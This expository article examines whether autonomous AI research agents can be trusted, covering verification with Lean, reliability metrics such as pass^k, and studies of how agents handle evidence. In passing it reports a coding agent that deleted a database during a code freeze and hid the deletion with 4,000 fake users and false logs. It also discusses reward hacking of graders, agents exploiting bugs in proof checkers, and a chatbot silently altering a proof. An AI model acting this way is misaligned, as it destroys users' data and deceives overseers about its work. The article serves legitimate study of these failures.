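# Can autonomous AI research be made reliable? Verification, open problems and safety built into the environment

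## What research agents are and what it means to trust them

A research agent is an AI system, built on a large language model, that chooses its own next step in at least one stage of research: finding a question, reading the literature, running experiments, analysing results or writing them up. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, distinguish agents from tools by who picks the next action, so a model that a person prompts at every step is a tool. An AI scientist is a research agent meant to carry out the whole cycle from question to written result. Some researchers use the term more strictly. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, expects such a system to revise its hypotheses based on its experiments, and does not count a language model as an AI scientist merely because it writes papers.

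Agents can now finish a manuscript with little human help, so the debate has moved from whether they can complete a study to whether its findings should be believed. A related dispute is whether developers should pursue safety by trying to train a model that behaves well or by building limits into the files, permissions, graders and instruments around it.

### One study from question to paper

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three papers written by their system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them scored well enough for acceptance. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presents that paper with its code and the team's own critique of both, so an outsider can follow the work from start to finish.

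The study asks whether a small change in training helps a neural network cope with new combinations of familiar parts. The network reads short arithmetic expressions such as "3+4" and predicts the answer. The change adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty is the average squared change in the network's internal state from one symbol to the next, and λ sets its weight. It was meant to make the parts easier to recombine by making the internal states smoother. The system trained networks on 1,000 random expressions and tested them on 200 that, according to the manuscript, they had not seen. The ordinary network got about 84% of the test right. The penalty did not improve on that, and the paper reported this as a negative result.

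The *base model* is the trained language model inside the agent, apart from the software around it. An agent can use several base models. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the experiment code, OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises the code, and GPT-4o inspects the figures.

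The *scaffold* is the software loop that turns a base model into an agent. It formats a prompt, passes the model's requests to the right tools, adds the results to the conversation history, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*). The AI Scientist-v2 has an elaborate scaffold that grows a tree of experiments through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. At each node, the base model writes a plan and a program, and the scaffold runs the program. If the program crashes, the scaffold marks the node as buggy, and a later node may attempt a repair. At the end of each stage, a language-model judge picks the node that the next stage starts from.

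The *environment* is everything the agent acts in and through. Here it included a Python interpreter, a library of datasets, a literature database, a compute budget and the human team. Nobody edited the code or the text, but the people had more influence than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. They supplied the workshop's theme, picked three ideas from about forty that the system generated, ran each idea several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. That last step is *post-hoc selection*, which means choosing which result to report after seeing how all the attempts came out.

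A *verifier* is a check outside the model's own judgment that accepts or rejects a result, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a physical measurement. This study had only weak verifiers. The interpreter rejected programs that crashed and the test set measured accuracy, but no check compared the manuscript with the program behind it. The judge that ranked the experiments was a language model, so it does not count as a verifier.

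The *trace* is the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls, code and outputs. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence of events, each with a type, a time, some content and a hash. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the event and the previous event's hash, so altering one event invalidates every hash that follows.

Yamada and colleagues read the code and found that the data generator drew two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator, which allows at most 81 expressions per operator. When they regenerated the data ten times with two operators, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set, so the test mostly measured memory rather than generalisation. The true overlap was probably higher, because two operators give only 162 possible expressions and 1,000 random draws cover nearly all of them. Counting each repeated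 test expression only once and dividing by 200 gives roughly 57%.

The manuscript also wrongly describes the penalty as applying to the network's hidden states. The code applies it to the embeddings, the network's first representation of each input symbol. The manuscript describes a variant with an attention mechanism as no better than the baseline, but its figure shows that variant at 100%. When the team reran both networks on numbers from 10 to 19, the attention variant fell to 56% and the baseline fell from 85% to zero.

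### Four meanings of "reliable"

In the simplest sense, trusting a research claim means believing it is true. The paper may well be right that the penalty is useless, but a contaminated test is poor evidence for that. False claims can also come from weak baselines, invented citations or post-hoc selection.

"Reliable" can also mean repeatable, which for agents can apply to the finished program or to the agent's own run. Anyone can rerun the program with the same random seed and should get much the same numbers, including any errors caused by the leak. Rerunning the agent can give a different result because language models sample their output at random. The team had several manuscripts to choose from because different runs produced different ones.

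An outsider should also be able to check the result without trusting the agent or its makers, which requires the code, the data and ideally the trace. Someone found the overlap by reading the data generator. In the two workshop reviews that the team published, the reviewers asked for more intuition and broader experiments but did not mention the overlap. Most published systems come with code, but Ding and colleagues found that only a minority come with the seeds or traces needed to repeat a run.

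Finally, a reliable agent does nothing unauthorised or harmful while producing its result. These are separate conditions, since two runs can reach the same harmless outcome while only one stays within what the user permitted, as *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, require the authority an action exercises to lie within the authority the user granted. An agent that needs one folder but uses a tool with access to the whole account may finish its task and damage nothing, yet still exceed its authority. The traditional remedy in computer security is *least privilege*, giving a program only the access its present task needs.

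An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, an agent that copies the answer key gives a correct answer but behaves improperly, and an agent that respects every permission can still write a leaky test.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields: consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when failures occur. It treats all four as separate from capability. Its score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets 0.36 and one that always fails gets a perfect 1. Scoring consistency this way makes sense if the aim is to predict what an agent will do next, but a scientific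 result also has to be true.

In the debate over research agents, "safety" has a broader meaning than in that scheme. It covers preventing harm, such as deleted databases, leaked secrets or dangerous laboratory procedures, and protecting research integrity from tampering with graders, data or records. The main threat to integrity is *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. One set of barriers can serve both purposes. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) runs its agents inside a sealed container, which protects files elsewhere on the machine. It also keeps the grading program outside the agents' workspace, so they can submit solutions and receive scores but cannot read or rewrite the grader. A single failure can also involve both harm and a loss of integrity. Ng and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a database during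 a code freeze, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion.

### One success or every success

Because agents vary from one attempt to the next, researchers report two different measures of success. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used it for programs that a test suite can check. *pass^k*, which *τ-bench* (2024) proposed for work such as customer service, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

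pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.2^5), but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (0.8^5).

Which figure matters depends on whether the user has a verifier. A user with a good test suite can run five attempts and keep one that passes, so 99.97% fairly describes what they get. Without a verifier, the user doesn't know which of the five to keep. The workshop experiment is closer to pass@k, because Yamada and colleagues tested whether their system could produce at least one acceptable paper. They did not establish how often it would.

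An average of 80% over many tasks does not license the same arithmetic. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the success probability as belonging to each task, for a given agent and grader, and the spread across tasks changes the answer a great deal:

| How an 80% average arises | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 99.97% | 33% |
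| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | 99.5% | 54% |
| Four fifths of the tasks always succeed, one fifth never do | 80% | 80% |

Only repeated runs can distinguish these cases. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks. Such repetition is far from standard practice, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes much published work for reporting only the single-attempt rate, too often from one run. On research tasks, pass^k can fall steeply as attempts increase. When Ríos-García and colleagues had agents using models from 2024 and 2025 identify molecules from spectra and unknown ions from chemical tests, pass^k fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

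### From DENDRAL to The AI Scientist

Automated science is older than language models, and its early systems were easier to audit. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed DENDRAL at Stanford from 1965. It worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the molecule's fragments. It generated candidate structures, compared each with the spectrum and eliminated those that did not fit. Every step followed explicit rules that a chemist could inspect.

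Unlike DENDRAL, which worked on data that people gave it, the robot scientist Adam ran its own experiments. It represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King, who led the work, calls Adam the first machine to make novel scientific discoveries this way. The main report appeared in 2009. Adam's successor, Eve, described in 2015, screened compounds for new drugs and used the results of each round to determine the next. King considers Eve the origin of the *self-driving laboratory*, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

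Language models made such systems far more general, but checking their results did not keep up. An early example is ChemCrow, a 2023 agent that gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools. Ding and colleagues recount that when ChemCrow's developers had GPT-4 grade the agent's work, it could not reliably distinguish right results from wrong ones. In 2024 Sakana AI and its partners released the first version of The AI Scientist, which went from idea to finished paper but needed a human-written code template for each topic. The 2025 version dropped the templates and produced the arithmetic study. In the *Nature* paper on this work, published in March 2026, Lu and colleagues note that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

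### What agents can do as of December 2026

Agents can now take a computational study from question to manuscript, beat the best published human results on some problems that a program can score, and prove theorems that proof-checking software accepts. General-purpose coding agents do much of this without a specialised research scaffold. Xin and colleagues put such agents in a carefully built environment, where they set records on three mathematical optimisation problems and a GPU programming task. One of the records, for packing 26 circles into a square, cost less than $11, though it improved on the previous best only in the fifth decimal place. However, when Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage data analysis and includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. On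 one group of its tasks, 11 of 13 agents solved no task in all three attempts. On another group, GPT-6 Astra solved a task every time if it solved it at all.

### Five positions

Researchers differ on where trust in research agents should come from. Some hold that a discovery is trustworthy when an outside check (a proof checker, an executable test or a measurement) decides what counts. Ríos-García and colleagues want to change the model, because they find that the base model determines how an agent handles evidence and that the scaffold contributes little. Xin and colleagues would design the research environment so that capable agents can explore but cannot tamper with their scores. Ng and colleagues, like Li and Zhao, put safety in software outside the model, which checks each action against granted permissions or requires evidence before accepting work as done. Others look to scientific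 institutions. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that journals may come to require an agent's full trace along with its paper.

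## The view that an outside checker makes discovery reliable

Ding and colleagues would let a verifier decide whether a result counts, so the quality of the model's reasoning matters less. The argument relies on answers being easier to check than to find, since an answer that takes millions of guesses to find may take seconds to check. With a sound verifier, even a model that is wrong 99.9% of the time can be useful, because its wrong guesses waste computing time but never reach a reader. Outsiders can also repeat the check without knowing anything about the model.

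### Searching for programs that a test can score

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, is a simple example of this idea. A person writes a basic starting program, with one function for the model to improve, and an evaluator that runs candidate programs and scores their output. The scaffold then puts a few high-scoring programs from a database into a prompt, and the language model tries to write a better version. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid answer. Otherwise the program goes into the database with its score. This loop can repeat millions of times.

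One of FunSearch's results concerns the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the evaluator only has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, that the third point is not also in it.

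AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor, edits whole code files and ranks them with tests written for each task. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Anyone can easily check this method too, by expanding the 48 products and comparing the result with the 4,096 coefficients that define the multiplication.

An evaluator can confirm only what it computes. The cap set check proves that a 512-point set exists, but not that a 513-point set is impossible. When the score is a program's speed or its accuracy on sample data, it holds only for the machine or sample tested. The check is also reliable only if the agent cannot tamper with the evaluator, so some designers keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach.

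### Proof in Lean

A proof checker can settle general claims that no finite set of tests could cover. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, and mathematicians mostly use Lean, a system Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

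In Lean, statements and proofs are both expressions in a precise language, and Lean's rules determine whether a proof proves exactly the given statement. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every inference in a proof follows one of the rules. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that all proofs have to pass the kernel. A language model can therefore search for a proof by any means, including guesswork, without anyone having to trust the search.

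Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, illustrates the difference between a statement and a proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles because it is well formed, but a proof of it will not.

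New proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that by Hales's count contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently, people had to translate proofs by hand into a form a computer can check. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI has made translation much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its system had generated in 11 days. An outsider can check such a proof, but sometimes only with a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

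### What AI proved in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers presenting 372 results, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle in which each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. For example, a constraint might require that x − y leave remainder 3 when divided by 7. The conjecture is that, with enough possible values per variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. It follows that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to compute an approximation even slightly better than the standard one.

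OpenAI published the proof with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human yet understood it, or almost any of the other proofs in the release. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. To learn what one central component was supposed to achieve, Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. Because the argument was so hard to follow, confidence in the result came mostly from the checker.

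Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, says that there is some constant c > 0 for which every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out a polynomial factor, it is at most

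2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. Dividing the exponent by n leaves C · log log n / √(log n), which tends to zero as n grows and so eventually drops below any fixed c. That refutes the hypothesis. The decline is very slow, though. With C = 1 and logarithms in base 2, the ratio is still about 0.66 when n is 2^100, so the bound alone promises no speed-up on formulas of practical size.

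This result has support beyond Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered. That proof also has a Lean formalisation. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Fortnow had not verified the proof personally but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have needed retraction. This record favours certified results, but the numbers are small. According to Buzzard, about 45% of the papers in OpenAI's release came with some Lean code, and a single sign error led to the retraction of three papers that had none. Three retractions among roughly 400 uncertified papers is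 under 1%. At that rate, we would expect only two or three retractions among the 325 or so papers with Lean code even if the code made no difference, so their clean record might be luck. The way Lean checks proofs is a stronger reason to trust a certified theorem than the retraction record.

### The ladder of verification

Most research claims are not theorems, so Ding and colleagues rank the signals a reader can use to judge whether an agent's result is right. Sound formal verifiers such as Lean rank highest. Executable tests, like the evaluators in FunSearch, and physical measurements come next. Human judgment, weak signals and a model's own opinion rank lowest.

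The order reflects how easily an error can get past each kind of check. Lean cannot accept a false theorem if its kernel works correctly. A program can pass a test suite and still fail on an untested input, and a researcher can misinterpret an accurate measurement. A model's opinion offers the least protection because the model that made an error may also fail to detect it.

Most current research agents rely on checks well below the strongest kind. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems, mainly for computing and machine-learning research, and found nine that feed their results back into the next round without a person. Seven of the nine only rerun experiments mechanically, and an eighth relies on its makers' word that the feedback is valid. Only CAMEO, a 2020 materials-science system that predates today's language-model agents, used an externally validated measurement inside its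 loop. The best evidence for the checker view therefore comes from mathematics, while the systems that most need checking usually have weaker signals, and some fields have no easy check at all.

### When the formal statement is not the claim

Even when a paper comes with Lean code, a reader has to check that the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the paper. Buzzard puts this first among the questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, ahead of whether the code compiles. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem whenever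 there was Lean code would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

A November preprint from OpenAI has a subtler gap between its theorem and the Lean version. It concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest ω for which multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω arithmetic operations. The school method gives 3, and the best bound before October 2026 was about 2.37. One paper in the October release lowered it to 9/4. The November preprint claims that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no algorithm can do substantially better. According to Torres (2026), in issue *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, the paper's theorem includes algorithms that use division, but the Lean version covers only those that don't.

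This difference matters for only half of the claim. An algorithm without division is still an algorithm, so a fast one proves that the exponent is at most 9/4 in either setting. Proving that the exponent is at least 9/4 requires ruling out every faster algorithm, and the Lean theorem rules out only those without division. An algorithm that divides could in principle be faster. A result from 1973 probably closes this gap. Volker Strassen showed how to remove divisions from computations of this kind with few extra operations, at least over infinite number systems. The paper's theorem may therefore be entirely correct, but it depends on an argument outside the Lean proof, which readers have to check themselves.

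A mismatch between the formal statement and the paper is not always serious. OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT gives a slightly weaker running-time bound than the paper, but it still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Readers need to know whether the formal statement is strong enough to support the paper's conclusion.

Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom used its system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions. The best evidence that they are correct is that the theorem has a proof, since a wrong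 definition would probably have made it false. This inference is reasonable but much weaker than a Lean check. The strongest signal on the ladder therefore depends partly on human judgment, which Ding and colleagues place near the bottom.

A separate problem arises when the formal and written theorems agree but their proofs differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected it without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the theorem, which was true, even though the original argument was wrong.

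They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean result is weaker because it needs five, and it is proved differently. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. They object that Lean has not checked the intermediate claims as written, which matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse one of those estimates in other work.

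Outsiders can run many of these checks themselves, and institutions are starting to organise them. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a registry of Lean-verified mathematics. Tao writes that anyone relying on a Lean file must first establish that the proofs pass, that they contain no cheats such as added axioms, and that the formal statements mean what the informal ones claim. Software can check the first two, but the third needs someone who understands both the mathematics and the Lean code.

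### A proof that nobody had read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude. The original Riemann Hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, which means that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of its predicted value. The generalized version extends this to a larger family of functions that mathematicians use to study primes in arithmetic progressions. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035*.

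This release had no written proof that could differ from the Lean one. Specialists had vetted Mathlib's statement of the original hypothesis before this proof existed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared one day after the release and certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

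They also dealt with the possibility of a faulty checker. Breitner recounts that earlier in 2026, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Aaronson notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. Breitner had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to.

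The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers written in different programming languages, so a bug would have had to appear in all of them to let a false proof through. Two of the checkers, one of them Breitner's, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. The volunteers also worked from an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the five main theorems, including the generalised hypothesis, depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

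Comparing the Lean proof with another proof shows how much this procedure achieved. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The Lean proof was much longer and nobody could follow it, but within a day mathematicians had good reason to believe its conclusion.

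They did not know why the conclusion was true. On November 24 the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, to study the proof. Torres lists its goals as coordinating the checking and simplification, producing a proof that people can read, sorting out the related literature, and studying the new mathematics in the proof. Aaronson had predicted that this would probably take years.

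On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein checked it the next day, and six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein was also writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. By November 22 the guide was 265 pages long but did not prove the central inequality. It reduced the inequality to thirteen hypotheses, all of them still at least partly unproved. So far AI has made much more visible progress on shortening a proof than on explaining it.

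### Explanation and credit

Mathematicians also expect a proof to come with an explanation and credit to earlier work, and a checker tests for neither. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Huiberts says OpenAI's preprints fail this standard. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, sees tremendous ideas in some of the papers but calls the writing atrocious and the attribution unacceptable. Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant or confusing. Lean checks only whether the logic is valid, so it would accept the proof with those citations removed. It also doesn't check whether a result is new, and only 38% of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined reported any method for checking novelty.

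People now supply what the checker leaves out. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite OpenAI's papers and complete their citations. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT appeared on a preprint site with a label recording that humans understood "some parts" of it.

Defenders of the checker view can reply that none of this makes the theorems less true, and that mathematicians can use certified results to decide which arguments are worth trying to understand. The 3-SAT case supports this reply, since clearer proofs followed within days. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that truth and understanding are harder to separate than this, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Someone still has to choose the statement that Lean will check, and that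 choice requires the kind of understanding Cohn describes.

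## The view that the model itself must learn to reason scientifically

A chemist who identifies an unknown compound has no proof checker like Lean to confirm the answer. Other chemists judge the result partly by how the chemist reached it, including the order of the tests and whether contrary results changed the conclusion. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that current agents follow this process badly and that the base model is at fault. An agent that ignores contrary evidence may still get the right answer, but nobody knows how it will do on the next problem. Kevin Jablonka, a materials chemist in Jena who co-wrote the study, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that people usually can't trust a scientific result unless they also trust the process behind it.

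### How agents handled evidence

The study covers more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. Four are workflows with a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent must form and test hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from spectra, identify dissolved ions with chemical tests, or infer a hidden network of resistors from measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

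The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool requests in a single stream of text. In the other scaffold, it makes structured tool calls. Agents did well on guided workflows and worse as problems became more open. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of the ion tasks when there were three to five common candidates, but 28% when there were 15 or more.

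To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues turned a sample of the ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, it drew arrows between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. It had to support each label and arrow with a quotation from the trace. The team then searched the graphs for predefined patterns. For example, they counted evidence as ignored if no arrow led from it to a later step.

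In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a molecule containing an isopropyl ester group. The molecule's simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" but then submitted it anyway, explaining that simulations are only approximate. The graph has an arrow for the contradiction but none leading to a revised hypothesis.

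Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in 7%. They ignored evidence less often in the hypothesis-driven domains (60%) than in the workflows (82%), but their overall pattern of reasoning hardly changed with the task.

### What the percentages count

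The first figure, 68%, is the share of traces in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Every tool output counts as evidence, including routine ones, so a longer trace has more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models on the tasks and made the most tool calls, but it ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

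The 26% figure is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. A more informative measure is how often an agent met a contradiction and left it unresolved, which happened in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. These rates are still worrying in a scientist, but they are much lower than one would expect from the headline numbers.

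Critics can also object that a language model labelled the traces, including its own. Three experts reviewed the labels and arrows in 25 traces and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time. However, they were checking annotations the model had already supplied, and they marked nearly all of them correct, so high agreement was almost guaranteed. Cohen's kappa between the experts averaged only 0.067, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ríos-García and colleagues reply that kappa is misleading when one answer dominates, and prefer an adjusted version that gives 0.853.

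Neither statistic measures how often the model left out an arrow it should have included. It was instructed to omit arrows when uncertain, and a missing arrow makes evidence count as ignored, so the 68% may be too high. The appendix is also inconsistent, since its text reports evidence-driven revision in 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces but the table it refers to gives 41%.

A separate part of the study avoids the labelling problem. Human experts marked the behaviour of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 773 traces, without using the graphs. They found 1,465 steps where an agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information, and 973 steps with wrong reasoning. So the finding that these agents often mishandled evidence doesn't depend on the language-model labels, even if the exact percentages do.

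### The case for blaming the base model

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines success. They gave each model a quiz in each domain, with separate questions for knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the answers to a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They then used the ability estimates, along with the domain, the breadth of the task and the scaffold, to predict success on the full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the combination of domain and breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

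The last figure compares two simple scaffolds, so it is weak evidence of what a better-designed environment could achieve. It is also an average, and some of the individual effects were large. GPT-OSS-120B solved every surface-building task with structured tool calls and none with ReAct, probably in part because it often produced badly formatted output.

In another experiment, the team put part of a successful trace in the conversation history of a new attempt, either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The software reran every tool call, and the agent continued as if it had taken the steps itself. One or two good steps raised the success rate when the task was to predict material properties. On spectra, ions and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. Nearly complete traces from failed runs cut success on spectra and ions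 to 12% or less. Providing only the first one or two steps also did little for consistency. On spectra and ions, pass^k fell about as steeply as it did without them.

They conclude that scaffolding alone cannot repair the reasoning, and that the reasoning itself must become a target of training. The head-start experiment supports this only modestly, because it gave agents part of a solution rather than making them follow a procedure for handling evidence at each step.

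### Four obstacles in the search for a battery material

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument about how developers train and use these models. Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan are authors of both papers, so the second does not independently support the first. Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences and accept that proof checkers make autonomous work easier in mathematics. Their running example is the solid electrolyte, a material that would carry ions through a battery in place of today's liquid. A useful one must conduct ions well, stay stable against the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture.

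Bisht and colleagues begin with the choice of problem. A program can compute how well a candidate material conducts ions, but it is much harder to quantify how easily it could be manufactured or recycled. Agents need a score to optimise, so they tend to pursue measurable goals at the expense of ones that may matter more. As evidence, Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% reduction in the range of topics studied. That reduction is small and concerns problems that people chose, so it shows a pressure on researchers more than a defect in the models.

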